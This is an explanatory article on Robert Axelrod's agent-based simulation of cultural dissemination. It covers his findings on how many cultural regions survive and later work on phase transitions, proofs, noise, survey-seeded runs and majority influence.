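# Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination and emergent polarization

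## How does Axelrod's model work, and what did he find?

Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination is a computer simulation of how people pick up language, habits and beliefs from those around them. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, published it in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). The simulated people copy their neighbours, and are more likely to copy those with whom they already have more in common. Although every exchange makes two neighbours more alike, the population often settles into several regions, each with nothing in common with the regions next to it.

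Axelrod built the model to explain why differences last if people grow more alike whenever they interact. This was hard to explain with the mathematical models of the 1950s and 1960s, in which people shift their opinions some fraction of the way towards the opinions of others. Such a population always reaches consensus as long as chains of influence connect everybody (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017, *Models of Social Influence*), but people in real societies plainly continue to disagree.

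Axelrod listed seven explanations that social scientists had offered for why differences between people persist. Groups may set themselves apart on purpose. Some people may want to be different while others copy them, which produces fashion. People may prefer extreme positions, or their traits may change at random, as languages do over centuries. Similar people may move close together until groups live separately. People may have some interests that others can't easily influence, and surroundings or technology may change faster than people can adapt. Axelrod accepted that each explanation was valid under particular conditions. But he objected that none of them took account of homophily, the tendency to interact more with similar people, and he wanted to know what homophily and copying would do on their own.

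Axelrod used an agent-based model, in which a programmer gives simple rules to many simulated individuals, called agents, lets them interact, and watches what happens to the population. Axelrod's agents do not plan or bargain, and the model has no churches, schools or governments. A reviewer for the *American Political Science Review*, who still urged publication, wrote: "No one makes choices. No one seeks to influence anyone else." Axelrod left all this out deliberately, to see how much cultural order could arise without it. He got the paper published on his third attempt, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

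### The rule

An agent's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion or style of dress. Each feature takes one of several possible values, called traits. F stands for the number of features and q for the number of traits each feature can have at the start. With F = 5 and q = 10, five digits describe a culture. The cultural similarity of two agents is the share of features on which they have the same trait.

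The agents occupy fixed sites on a square grid, and Axelrod suggests thinking of each site as a homogeneous village. An interior site has four neighbours (north, east, south and west), a site on the edge has three and a corner site two. The computer assigns every site a random culture and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a site at random (the active site), and pick one of its neighbours at random.
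2. Let the two interact with probability equal to their cultural similarity.
3. If they interact, pick at random one feature on which they differ, and change the active site's trait to the neighbour's. If they are already identical, nothing changes.

In Axelrod's example, a site with culture 82330 has a southern neighbour with culture 67730. They share the last two of their five features, so their similarity is 40% and they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they interact and the first feature changes, the active site becomes 62330. Its similarity to the neighbour rises to 60%, making another interaction between them more likely.

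The same step also cuts the site off from another neighbour. In Axelrod's starting grid, the site to the west has culture 87254. Before the change, the two sites shared only the 8 in first place; afterwards they share no traits and can no longer interact. A rule that only makes interacting pairs more alike can therefore produce a border, because copying a trait from one neighbour can remove the only trait shared with another.

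Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, because identical neighbours have nothing to copy and completely different neighbours never interact. Physicists call this frozen state an absorbing state, and every run must reach one. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, which analyses the model as a random process, bases this conclusion on the fact that some sequence of events leads from any state to a frozen one. For instance, one region could absorb every bordering site with which it shares a trait, until no such sites remain. The next region could then do the same, with the first resuming whenever it again shares a trait with a bordering site. Because the number of possible states is finite and such a sequence always has some chance of occurring, one eventually does. It is much harder to calculate which frozen state a run will reach. A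 ten by ten grid with F = 5 and q = 10 has 10^500 possible states, so Axelrod relied on simulation.

### What "polarization" means here

A cultural region is a connected set of sites with identical cultures. Axelrod measured polarization by counting the regions that remain in the frozen state. By polarization he did not mean two hostile camps or extreme views. Traits are unordered labels, so trait 9 is no more extreme than trait 4. Flache and colleagues call this outcome fragmentation and reserve "bi-polarization" for a population that splits into two increasingly opposed factions. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) also treats fragmentation and polarization as separate phenomena.

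The model can produce two camps with opposite traits on every feature, but only when each feature has just two possible traits (q = 2). A neighbour who differs on everything must then hold the opposite trait on every feature, and anyone who differs from that neighbour on everything must have the original culture. At most two cultures can therefore survive, and more can survive only if q is at least three.

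### How many regions survive

In Axelrod's sample run, on a ten by ten grid with F = 5 and q = 10, most neighbours began with one trait or none in common. After 20,000 events (an event is one activation of a site), some regions had grown to four or five sites. After 80,000 events four regions remained, one of which differed from the largest on a single feature. By 81,000 events the largest had absorbed it. The remaining three regions had no traits in common across their borders, so the run ended.

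The three regions left at the end of the sample run were very unequal in size. The largest had 91 sites before it took in the last four, which left only five for the other two regions combined. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine senses of polarization. One of them, size parity, is high when the groups are about equally large. By that standard the run ended with hardly any polarization, which a count of regions doesn't show because it ignores their size.

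Chance also matters a good deal. Axelrod repeated the run 100 times with different random choices. The median number of regions was again three, but 14% of the runs ended in a single culture and 10% in more than six regions.

He then varied the number of features and traits, running the model ten times for each combination. The table shows the average number of surviving regions and, in brackets, the chance that two neighbours have nothing in common at the start.

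| | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 5 | 1.0 (0.33) | 3.2 (0.59) | 20.0 (0.71) |
| F = 10 | 1.0 (0.11) | 1.0 (0.35) | 1.4 (0.50) |
| F = 15 | 1.0 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.21) | 1.2 (0.36) |

One might expect that a more complex culture would leave more regions, whichever way it is more complex. More traits per feature do have that effect. More features have the opposite one, and the bracketed figures explain why. Two random traits match with probability 1/q and differ with probability 1 − 1/q. Since the computer assigns the features independently, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, as *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (2010) sets out, and the chance of no match at all is

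(1 − 1/q)^F.

Raising q makes neighbours less likely to match on any one feature, while raising F gives them more features on which to match, and one match is enough for them to start copying each other. With q = 10, going from five features to ten lowers the chance that two neighbours start with no traits in common from 0.59 to 0.35, and the average number of regions falls from 3.2 to 1.0.

Across all nine combinations, the average number of regions never falls as the chance of sharing nothing rises, but the relation is far from proportional. The average stays constant while the chance is below 0.35, and climbs from 1.4 to 20.0 as the chance goes from 0.50 to 0.71. Axelrod concluded that differences are hardest to resolve through social influence when there are few issues and many possible positions on each.

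Ten runs is a small sample when single runs vary so much. *Model 10*, a programming tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, got an average of 4.8 distinct cultures from ten runs with F = 5 and q = 10, compared with Axelrod's 3.2. With ten and fifteen features, it matched his average of 1.0. Axelrod's exact averages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that more features lead to fewer cultures is reliable.

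Larger neighbourhoods made convergence easier. Axelrod let interior sites interact with eight neighbours, by adding the diagonals, and then with twelve. Averaged over the nine combinations of F and q, the number of regions fell from 3.4 with four neighbours to 2.5 with eight and 1.5 with twelve. Most of the 3.4 average comes from one combination, F = 5 and q = 15, which produced 20.0 regions. With those values, about a quarter of interior sites begin with nothing in common with any of their four neighbours, whereas fewer than 2% would if they had twelve.

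Finally, Axelrod varied the size of the territory. With conditions held fixed at F = 5, q = 15 and four neighbours, the number of regions rose with the size of the grid to a peak of about 23 at 12 by 12 sites, then fell to about six at 50 by 50 and about two at 100 by 100. A first comparison of grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 sites had shown little difference. Its 810 runs gave averages of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.2 regions, but these averages mixed all nine kinds of culture and all three neighbourhoods.

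A territory of 10,000 villages ended up with fewer cultures than one of 144. Axelrod at first suspected a programming error, but an independent team rebuilt the model and confirmed the result. The edges of the map didn't cause it either. When he removed them by joining north to south and east to west, the number of regions still rose and then fell as the territory grew, with a somewhat earlier and lower peak.

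### Two dialects on a line

To explain the decline, Axelrod began with a much smaller case of six sites in a row from west to east. The four western sites have culture 11111 and the two eastern ones 11112. He calls two cultures this close "dialects". Only the two sites on either side of the border can change. If the fourth site copies the fifth, the border moves one place west, and if the fifth copies the fourth, it moves one place east. The border keeps moving until it reaches one end of the row and a single dialect is left.

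Axelrod assumes that both moves are always equally likely, so the border follows a random walk. Each dialect's chance of winning equals its starting share of the row, which gives the western one a probability of 4/6, or two thirds. It is more likely to win only because the border starts closer to the eastern end.

Under the rule as he stated it, the exact figure is slightly different. An end site has only one neighbour and picks that neighbour every time it is active, whereas the other sites divide their attention between two. A dialect that has shrunk to one end site is therefore twice as likely to lose that site as to win back the next one. The row behaves like a voter model, a much-studied process in which each agent holds one of two opinions and copies a random neighbour. (The two dialects are 80% similar, which only slows things down.) Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple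 and Complex Networks*, shows that an opinion's chance of taking over equals its initial share when every site counts in proportion to its number of neighbours. For the western dialect this gives

(1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 7/10.

In *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel prove this for any network. A site with k neighbours picks any given one with probability 1/k. If its opinion also counts k times, the two factors cancel, so for any two neighbours who disagree, the expected gain from one copying the other equals the expected loss from the reverse. The weighted share therefore stays constant on average. It must end at either one or zero, so the chance that it ends at one equals the share at the start.

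Axelrod concluded from the dialects that the loss of a minority practice, even outside simulations, is not by itself evidence that the practice was inferior. In the row of six sites, nobody gains anything by switching, but the minority dialect still disappears in seven runs out of ten because a small group is more exposed to a run of bad luck. When a rare custom dies out, observers tend to suppose that people gained something by dropping it, either because the custom was worse or because people benefit from doing as most others do, as is often true of driving on the right or left and of technical standards.

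Axelrod also warned that polarization need not come from a force that drives people apart, since the model contains none. He added that traits found together throughout a region need not have any natural connection, because copying alone can produce the combination.

### Why large territories end with few cultures

Thousands of such contests take place at once on the grid, inside cultural zones. A zone is a set of sites connected through neighbours that share at least one feature and so can still influence each other. A zone may hold many regions, which absorb one another until a single culture is left. In the sample run, dozens of regions remained after 40,000 events, but they already lay in the three zones that would become the three final regions.

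The borders between zones are more durable, since nobody can copy across them. Neighbours on opposite sides can still start to interact if one of them adopts a trait from its own zone that happens to match the other's. The zones can then begin to merge. This is possible only while different traits still circulate inside at least one of the zones. Once each zone has a single culture, no new traits reach the border and it becomes permanent.

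Larger territories take longer to settle, which gives traits much more time to spread to a border and make interaction across it possible. Axelrod found that the number of activations per site before a run freezes is almost exactly proportional to the number of sites. Each site needed about 10,000 activations on average on a 32 by 32 grid, about 26,000 on a 50 by 50 grid, and a little over 100,000 on a 100 by 100 grid, where one run takes about a billion events. A small grid has no room for many regions, and a very large one takes so long to settle that nearly all its borders disappear, so the number of regions left at the end is highest on grids of intermediate size.

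One run on the largest grid shows how thorough this is. With F = 5 and q = 15, about seven in ten pairs of neighbours have nothing in common at the start. The number of zones still dropped quickly to two, and the number of regions took more than four times as long to do the same. One of the two final regions had 9,999 sites and the other had one. The formula for the chance of sharing nothing describes only the starting grid, and in this run the many interactions that followed removed nearly all the initial differences.

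Axelrod used this result to suggest that European expansion from the fifteenth century onwards may have helped make Europe itself more homogeneous, because enlarging a cultural area can also make its older parts more alike.

The only relevant data he could find, from Terrell's *Human biogeography in the Solomon Islands* (1977), showed the opposite pattern. Islands of less than 100 square miles had one language each, and above that size the number rose by about one for every additional 190 square miles. Bromham, Yaxley and Cardillo have since compiled the languages of more than 13,000 inhabited islands, and they report in *Islands are hothouses of language diversity* that the number of languages again increases with area. The comment *Analysis of language diversity on islands requires adequate statistical modelling* praises the database but disputes the statistical model built on it, so the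 details are unsettled. Neither paper suggests the decline that Axelrod's simulation produced.

Axelrod replied with two reasons that Terrell's study suggests, which are that languages tend to diverge on large islands and that large islands have more varied environments. His model leaves out both. He wrote that it was an open question what would happen on a uniform territory without systematic divergence. The simulations suggest another possible reason. The decline applies to frozen states, which large territories take very long to reach. Well before freezing, the 100 by 100 grid held about a thousand regions. If the islands' languages are still changing, the number spoken today corresponds to the middle of a run, when a larger territory can easily contain more cultures than a small one. Axelrod's reply is fair, but the territory result then applies only to places that are uniform, free of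 divergence and left undisturbed for an extremely long time, and he had no example of one.

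## When does the model end in one culture, and when in many?

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, published a year before Axelrod's paper, Axtell, Axelrod and two colleagues (1996) tested whether a different program would give the same results. They used Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents ordinarily move about, gather food, trade, fight and reproduce. They switched all of this off, put one agent on every site and programmed Axelrod's copying rule. They then compared twelve sets of runs with his: nine for the combinations of F and q, and three for different sizes of territory.

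In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the two programs' results did not differ significantly. The exception was the 20 by 20 grid, where Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The difference came from the order in which agents acted. Axelrod's program picked a site at random every time, so some sites acted several times before others acted at all. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, which gave every agent exactly one turn per round. When Sugarscape also picked agents at random, its average rose to 14.8 and the difference was no longer significant. With either method, the 20 by 20 grid ended with fewer regions than the 10 by 10 grid, so the surprising decline Axelrod found did not depend on the order in which agents acted.

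The tests were not very demanding, because most compared only ten runs with ten others. With F = 5 and q = 10, averages of 3.2 and 5.3 regions passed as indistinguishable. Axtell and colleagues themselves noted that using fewer runs makes it easier for two programs to pass as equivalent.

### Letting agents mix

The same team then let agents move again. A hundred agents with F = 5 and q = 15 roamed a 50 by 50 landscape in search of food and exchanged traits with whoever was next to them. They ended with 1.1 cultures on average, compared with about 20 when agents were fixed. In a second experiment, the team ignored location and paired agents at random, and all ten runs ended in a single culture. Even with q = 30, seven of ten runs ended in one culture, and the other three ended in two or three.

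Differences last on Axelrod's grid partly because each agent has few contacts. With F = 5 and q = 15, about a quarter of interior sites initially have nothing in common with any of their four neighbours. For an agent who can meet all 99 others, the chance of having nothing in common with any of them is 0.71^99 (0.71 is the chance for a single pair), which is less than one in a hundred trillion. Mixing delays convergence, since neighbours separate before they agree, but eventually makes it far more complete.

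Stivala and Keeler (2016), in *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model*, studied cases between these extremes by keeping agents fixed and widening the neighbourhood in steps, from 4 sites to 12, 24 and more. With F = 5 and a large enough q, the largest cultural region stayed small up to a critical radius, beyond which one culture took over almost the whole grid. At the critical radius, runs with identical settings could end in either outcome.

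### A critical number of traits

Physicists call such a switch a phase transition. Cooling water by one degree usually changes little, but at the freezing point it turns the water to ice. *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence* (Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani, 2000) had already found one in Axelrod's model as the number of traits, q, varies.

One measure of order is the share of the grid that the largest region occupies once a run has frozen. A share near one means monoculture. On a big grid, a share near zero means fragmentation, because even the largest region is tiny. With F = 10, the share stays high as q increases, then drops suddenly at a critical value of about 300. The drop is steeper on larger grids, which suggests that it would be a true jump on an infinite grid. The same pattern appears for every number of features tested above two. With F = 2, however,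 the share shrinks gradually to zero as q approaches its critical value.

They call the one-culture phase "culturally polarized", which is the reverse of Axelrod's usage.

The distribution of region sizes helps explain why the change is sudden for F > 2 and gradual for F = 2. At q_c, the number of regions with s sites is roughly proportional to s^−τ. For F > 2, τ is about 2.6, and large regions are so rare that the average size stays small up to the transition. A region that fills the grid can then only appear all at once. For F = 2, τ is about 1.6. Because this is below two, the average size grows without limit as q falls towards q_c, so small regions can gradually build up into large ones.

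The critical value of 300 is on a different scale from Axelrod's 5, 10 and 15 traits. In the original model q is a whole number, so it can't be varied in small steps near the transition. Castellano and colleagues therefore drew the initial traits from a Poisson distribution, a bell-like distribution over whole numbers whose mean, q, can take any positive value. Traits near the mean are much more common than others, so two agents match more often than they would with q equally likely traits. Stivala and Keeler give the probability of a match as e^(−2q) I₀(2q), where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. For q = 300 this is about 1.6%, the same as with 61 equally likely traits.

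The time a run needs to freeze also changes at q_c. Above q_c, this time does not depend on the grid's size, while below it the number of activations per site grows in proportion to the number of sites, as Axelrod had found. An infinite grid below q_c would never freeze, and its regions would keep growing. For many values of q, activity falls almost to nothing and then climbs to a second peak before slowly declining, so a population can look nearly frozen before most of the convergence has happened.

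### Territory size again

In Axelrod's simulations, the number of regions rose and then fell as the grid grew. He used F = 5 and q = 15, which is below the transition at q_c, so a large enough grid must end in something close to one culture. The twenty or so regions on a medium-sized grid survive only because the grid is not larger. Above q_c, the number of regions grows in proportion to the area, so it should not fall as the grid grows.

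Barbosa and Fontanari (2009), in *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination*, checked this with at least 1,000 runs for each point, where Axelrod had used between 10 and 40. With F = 3, the number of cultures rises and then falls for every q they tried below 16. From q = 16 it only rises, and it levels off at q^F, the number of possible cultures (4,096 for q = 16). This limit applies because they counted distant regions with the same culture as one culture. With F = 2 they found no decline for any q.

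Above q_c, most of the final diversity is left over from the random start. If a computer assigns cultures at random to A sites, the expected number of distinct cultures is

q^F (1 − e^(−A/q^F)).

This formula, which ignores all interaction, overestimates the number of cultures in the frozen state but follows the curve well.

Axelrod explained the decline by arguing that larger territories take longer to settle, which gives more borders time to dissolve. This describes what happens below q_c, but it cannot predict where q_c lies, and it doesn't apply above q_c, where larger territories take no longer to settle. Barbosa and Fontanari go a little too far in concluding that the decline has no first-principles explanation of the kind Axelrod looked for. They base this on the lack of an intuitive reason for the transition to occur at one value of q and not another.

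Axelrod's island data, in which the number of languages rose steadily with area, look more like the model above q_c than below it, but the resemblance is weak evidence. Barbosa and Fontanari cite an analysis of about 74 countries in which the number of languages grows roughly with the square root of area, whereas in the model it grows in direct proportion to area as long as q^F is much larger than the number of sites. They attach little significance to agreement or disagreement between the model and the data, because the model is so crude and languages are so hard to count.

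### What mathematicians have proved

The results so far rest on simulations and approximations. Most of the proofs concern agents on a line, each with two neighbours, where simulations suggest consensus when F is larger than q and fragmentation when F is smaller.

Nicolas Lanchier proved part of this in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*. On an infinite line with F = q = 2, the probability that any two agents differ falls to zero over time. When q is sufficiently larger than F, the expected number of regions grows in proportion to the length of the line. For example, with F = 5 and q = 12, the average region contains at most about 2.2 agents.

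Lanchier and Scarlatos extended the second result to the infinite line in *Fixation in the one-dimensional Axelrod model* (2013), proving that every agent eventually stops changing, without consensus, whenever F is at most about 0.567q, and also when F = 2 and q = 3. Lanchier and Schweinsberg had already proved consensus for q = 2 with any number of features. These results left cases such as F = 5 with q = 6, 7 or 8 as conjecture.

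The proofs track disagreements by placing a marker between two neighbours for every feature on which they differ. Whenever an agent copies a trait, one marker moves a step left or right with equal probability. If two neighbours differ on all F features, the border between them is frozen. When an agent differs from both neighbours on a feature and copies one of them, two markers collide. Both vanish if the neighbours agree with each other, and one remains if they disagree. With q = 2 the neighbours must agree, since only one other trait exists, so the disagreements gradually run out and the frozen borders dissolve. With three or more traits, many collisions leave a marker behind, and when q is large enough relative to F, some frozen borders last forever.

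Consensus on an infinite line doesn't guarantee consensus in a finite population. Simulations of long lines with F = q = 2 can freeze with at least one very large region among many tiny ones, which seems to contradict the theorem. In *The consensus in the two-feature two-state one-dimensional Axelrod model revisited*, Biral, Tilles and Fontanari (2015) showed that the results differ only because the simulations let each finite line freeze before considering longer lines, whereas the theorem starts with an infinite line and then lets time run. The simulations therefore better describe a finite population that has had time to settle.

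Results for a line do not carry over to a grid. On a line, five features and twelve traits leave regions of about two agents, but on Axelrod's 100 by 100 grid one culture covered all but one of the sites even with fifteen traits. A frozen border on a line blocks all influence between its two sides, while on a grid traits can spread around it. Stivala and Keeler name one exception to the focus on lines, Li's doctoral thesis *Axelrod's Model in Two Dimensions* (2014), which contains proofs for the grid. The values of q_c on the grid come from simulation.

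### Traits on a continuous scale

Whole-number traits make it hard to see how abrupt the transition is. In the original model with F = 2, the largest region covers about 40% of a large grid at q = 5 and almost none of it at q = 6, and q cannot take values in between. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025) report this in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, and therefore replace the traits with numbers between 0 and 1. Two traits count as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance, d. Agents otherwise interact and copy as before. A region is then a chain of neighbours, each within the tolerance of the next, so agents at opposite ends may differ considerably.

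With two cultural features (F = 2), the population fragments when d is below about 0.0784. Above that, a few large regions cover the grid. In October 2025 the three physicists reported a mixed transition, in which the largest region's fraction of the grid jumps at the threshold while the number of regions per site falls gradually to zero.

In July 2026, Reia, Campos and Fontanari withdrew their 2025 claim that the number of regions per site changes smoothly at the threshold. *Revisiting the non-equilibrium phase transitions of the continuous-trait Axelrod model* reports that this number jumps from about 0.089 to zero. The threshold of 0.0784 and the jump in the size of the largest region still stand. Near the threshold, some runs freeze in a fragmented state and others in a nearly uniform one. The 2025 paper averaged over both kinds of run, which hid the jump. The new paper uses the median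 and larger grids, up to 1,600 by 1,600 sites.

With F = 3, the number of regions per site clearly jumps from about 0.53 to zero. With F = 2, the jump is an extrapolation, though a good one, because the median still changes smoothly on every simulated grid. At d = 0.0780, the simulations imply 0.142 regions per site on an infinite grid. The best curve with a jump gives 0.143 there, and the best curve without one gives about 0.12.

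Reia and colleagues also re-examined the Poisson version. For F = 2, they confirmed a gradual transition at q = 3.10, the value reported in *The nature of the continuous nonequilibrium phase transition of Axelrod's model* (Peres and Fontanari, 2015). For F = 3, they confirmed a jump near q = 24. So with two features, whether the transition is gradual depends on the version of the model.

Converting the thresholds of the three versions to a common scale shows how they are related. The scale is the number of equally likely traits that would give two agents the same initial chance of matching on a feature. For continuous traits, Campos and colleagues give this number as 1/(d(2 − d)). For Poisson traits, it follows from the formula above.

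| Version | Threshold for F = 2 | Threshold for F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | between 5 and 6 traits | 16 traits |
| Poisson traits | q = 3.10, equivalent to 6.1 | q = 24, equivalent to 17 |
| Continuous traits | d = 0.0784, equivalent to 6.6 | d = 0.031, equivalent to 16 |

The thresholds nearly coincide on the common scale. For a given number of features, whether a population with randomly assigned traits ends in one culture or many depends mainly on how likely two neighbours are to agree on a feature at the start.

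### Starting from real opinions

In real populations, a person's view on one question often helps predict their views on others, whereas the features in Axelrod's starting grid are independent. Valori, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling long-term cultural diversity and short-term collective social behavior*, started the model from answers to a Eurobarometer survey, an opinion poll run for the European Commission. They used 161 questions, mostly about science, as the features, and formed thirteen groups of 500 people, one for each of twelve countries and one from across Europe.

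They compared these groups with two kinds of artificial population. In one, every answer was random. In the other, they shuffled the real answers to each question among the respondents, which kept each answer as popular as before but removed the correlations between answers to different questions.

In their version anyone can meet anyone, but two people interact only if their similarity exceeds a set threshold. Without the threshold, free mixing would probably end in a single culture, because under Axelrod's own rule one shared trait is enough for two people to interact, and people who answer 161 questions will almost always agree on something.

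With the same threshold for all three populations, the one with real answers ended with the most cultures. Real and shuffled respondents are equally far apart on average (0.295 in Germany, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the distances between real respondents vary about twice as much, with more pairs who are very alike and more who are very different. Real respondents form clusters, with smaller clusters inside them. People converge within their cluster while the clusters stay apart, so the number of final cultures is close to the number of initial clusters. Shuffled respondents form poorly separated clusters, which often merge. Since shuffling doesn't change the chance of agreement on each question, that chance alone cannot predict how a real population would end up, which also depends on which opinions tend to go together.

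Valori and colleagues also asked whether lasting diversity rules out collective action in the short run, such as a large swing in a vote. They assumed that people linked by a chain of sufficiently similar others all make the same yes-or-no choice. When the simulation started from random answers, any similarity threshold that allowed large-scale coordination also led to near uniformity in the long run. When it started from real survey answers, a moderate threshold allowed substantial coordination and substantial lasting diversity. Only the starting answers came from the survey, and the copying and coordination were simulated.

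The clusters also make it easier to predict which people will end up sharing a culture. Băbeanu, van de Vis and Garlaschelli (2017), in *Ultrametricity increases the predictability of cultural dynamics*, compared the initial clusters with the final groups over repeated runs and found that predictions were most reliable for real answers and least reliable for random ones. They then generated artificial respondents whose answers preserved, on average, only the nested pattern of clusters, and the final groups were again much more predictable than with shuffled or random answers.

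## Does the diversity survive random change, group pressure and mass media?

A frozen border lasts only because neighbours with nothing in common never interact. Bravo (2010), in *Cultural commons and cultural evolution*, objects that no boundary in the real world is perfectly impenetrable, and gives the example of six agents in a row. The three on the left have culture 01234 and the three on the right have 56789, so nothing can change under Axelrod's rule. But if completely different neighbours have even a tiny chance of interacting, an agent at the border will sooner or later copy a trait from the other side. The fourth agent, for example, might become 06789. It then shares one trait in five with its left-hand neighbour, so the two can interact under Axelrod's rule. However small the initial chance, the only state that can last forever is one in which all the agents are identical.

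A random change can reopen the border even if completely different neighbours never interact. If the fourth agent's first trait changes from 5 to 0, for example, its culture is again 06789. Under Axelrod's rule, there is a 40% chance that the next change restores the 5, because the fourth agent copies its right-hand neighbour, and this closes the border again. There is also a 40% chance that the fifth agent copies the 0, which carries the shared trait further into the right-hand region. In the remaining 20% of cases, one of the two agents at the border copies a second trait from the other, and the two cultures begin to merge. Most random changes don't create a shared trait, since with ten possible traits a new one matches the neighbour's only one time in ten. But nothing else changes in a frozen population, so a match eventually occurs.

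Random changes remove more borders than they create. *Cultural transmission and optimization dynamics*, by Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, explains why with a proof for agents on a line. Copying only moves or removes disagreements between neighbours. A random change can add disagreements, but only on one feature, and a new frozen border would need disagreements on every feature. So if the population settles after each random change, the number of regions can't rise.

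The evidence for the grid comes from simulation. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues used 100 by 100 sites with F = 10 and q = 60, which is enough traits for the grid to freeze in many small regions. They changed one trait of one agent, let the grid settle, and repeated this until a single culture was left. When they instead replaced all of an agent's traits at once, the grid stayed diverse if q was large enough, probably because an agent with an entirely new culture usually shares nothing with its neighbours and so can't connect two regions.

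### Slow noise and fast noise

Outside such an experiment, random changes, which Axelrod called cultural drift, also happen before a population has settled. In his 1995 notes, *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, Axelrod predicted that drift would dissolve borders and so promote homogeneity, but also that it could break up regions that had already formed. Both predictions turned out to be right, and which effect dominates depends on how often the changes occur.

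Klemm and colleagues added drift as a fourth step in the model. After each possible interaction, with probability r, the computer picks one agent and one feature at random and assigns a random trait. Without this noise, a 50 by 50 grid with F = 10 switches from one culture to many when q reaches about 50. With noise, q hardly matters unless q is very small. Infrequent noise leads to one culture and frequent noise to many, even for values of q that would give the opposite result without noise.

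What counts as slow depends on how long the population takes to absorb a change. In a uniform population, a new trait starts with one agent. The number of its carriers then follows a random walk, like the border between Axelrod's two dialects, until the trait has either died out or reached everybody. Klemm and colleagues estimated the average length of this walk by assuming that any agent can meet any other. For N agents it is roughly

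T = N ln N

steps. Random changes arrive on average once every 1/r steps. If 1/r is much longer than T, the population settles after each change, and the borders disappear one after another. If 1/r is much shorter than T, new traits arrive before copying has removed or spread the earlier ones, and variety builds up. For 10,000 agents, T is about 92,000 steps, or nine per agent. One random change per million steps would therefore lead to monoculture, and one per thousand steps to diversity.

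T grows with the population, so a larger population needs less noise to stay diverse. At any fixed noise rate, however low, a large enough population stays diverse. This reverses the pattern in Axelrod's simulations, where the largest territories ended with the fewest cultures.

Both outcomes now change over time instead of freezing. A small population has one culture most of the time, but now and then a new trait spreads to everyone and the shared culture changes. In a large population, variety persists while the individual cultures keep changing.

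Random change removes the transition at q_c. San Miguel, Eguíluz and colleagues write in *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* that drift "destroys the transition controlled by q". The number of traits, q, mattered because it determined how much variety the random start contained, and with noise the population eventually loses all trace of its start. Even extremely infrequent noise has this effect, though it then takes extremely long. So q_c describes populations that copy without mistakes, or real ones over periods too short for mistakes to matter.

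Klemm and colleagues also found a result that is more damaging to Axelrod's explanation. They removed homophily, so that agents copied their neighbours whether or not they had anything in common. With noise, the size of the largest region still depended in the same way on the noise rate, q and the number of agents. Without noise, diversity requires homophily, and Kennedy had found in 1998 that a population with neither always becomes uniform. But in a large, noisy population, diversity comes from the constant supply of new traits and would exist without homophily.

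### Listening to several neighbours at once

Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, found that cultural regions of a recognisable size existed only in a narrow range of noise rates, which became narrower as the population grew. Below this range everyone had the same culture, and above it hardly anyone shared a culture even with their neighbours. In a population of 10,000 with F = 5 and q = 15, the largest region covered 91% of the grid at a noise rate of 0.00001, 44% at 0.00005, and only about four agents at 0.0002.

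They traced the problem to Axelrod's assumption that agents are influenced by one neighbour at a time, and replaced his copying rule with this one:

1. Go through all the neighbours of the active agent, and count each as influential with probability equal to its similarity to the agent.
2. Pick at random a feature on which at least one influential neighbour differs from the agent.
3. Give the agent the trait that is most common among the influential neighbours. If its present trait is tied for most common, it keeps it.

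Suppose an agent has four neighbours, three identical to it and one that has just acquired a new trait. Under Axelrod's rule, the agent will eventually pick the deviant neighbour and then probably copy the new trait. Under Flache and Macy's rule, the three identical neighbours always count as influential and outvote the fourth. The deviant's own neighbours usually outvote it too, so it returns to the old trait. A random change at a border can still give two regions a trait in common, but the changed agent's neighbours in its own region normally reverse it before any trait crosses the border.

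Flache and Macy ran both rules on grids of 100, 1,024 and 10,000 agents, ten times for each setting. Without noise, Axelrod's rule left the two larger populations almost uniform. With influence from several neighbours, and neighbourhoods of up to 84 agents, the largest region contained 57% of the agents in the smallest population, 16% in the middle one and 2.2% in the largest.

They then added noise, at rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. This noise was harsher than Klemm and colleagues' because agents also sometimes ignored a neighbour who should have influenced them, or listened to one with whom they had nothing in common. Among 10,000 agents, the largest region still had only 233 to 608 members at every noise rate, or about 2% to 6% of the population. Among 1,024 agents, it covered 14% to 33%. The population of 100 became nearly uniform once the rate exceeded about 0.001. Small societies therefore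 tended towards one culture and large ones towards many, a pattern Axelrod had expected but his own model did not produce.

Under the new rule, more noise reduces diversity. Majorities suppress most new traits, so noise no longer breaks regions up, but agents who listen to the wrong neighbour still carry traits across borders. This suggests that all the borders might eventually disappear. To check, Flache and Macy ran some simulations ten times longer at a noise rate of 0.001. In the smallest population, the largest region grew from 82% to 94% of all agents. It grew only from 19% to 20% in the middle population, and from 274 to 296 agents in the largest. Large populations therefore stay diverse for a very long time, though perhaps not permanently.

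The effect also appears without large neighbourhoods or listening mistakes. In an earlier draft of the paper, Flache and Macy used Axelrod's 10 by 10 grid with four neighbours per agent and random trait changes as the only noise, at a rate of 0.001. After a million steps, an average of 8.3 regions remained when several neighbours influenced an agent, and 2.4 when only one did.

Flache and Macy's explanation requires conformity in addition to homophily and copying. In the published version, *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), they conclude that diversity may be sustained by groups' ability to discourage experimentation and innovation. The population then has many cultures, but people within each one can hardly try anything new. It is also unclear how much homophily contributes, since Flache and Macy mention a model by Parisi and colleagues in which majority influence produces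 lasting diversity without homophily.

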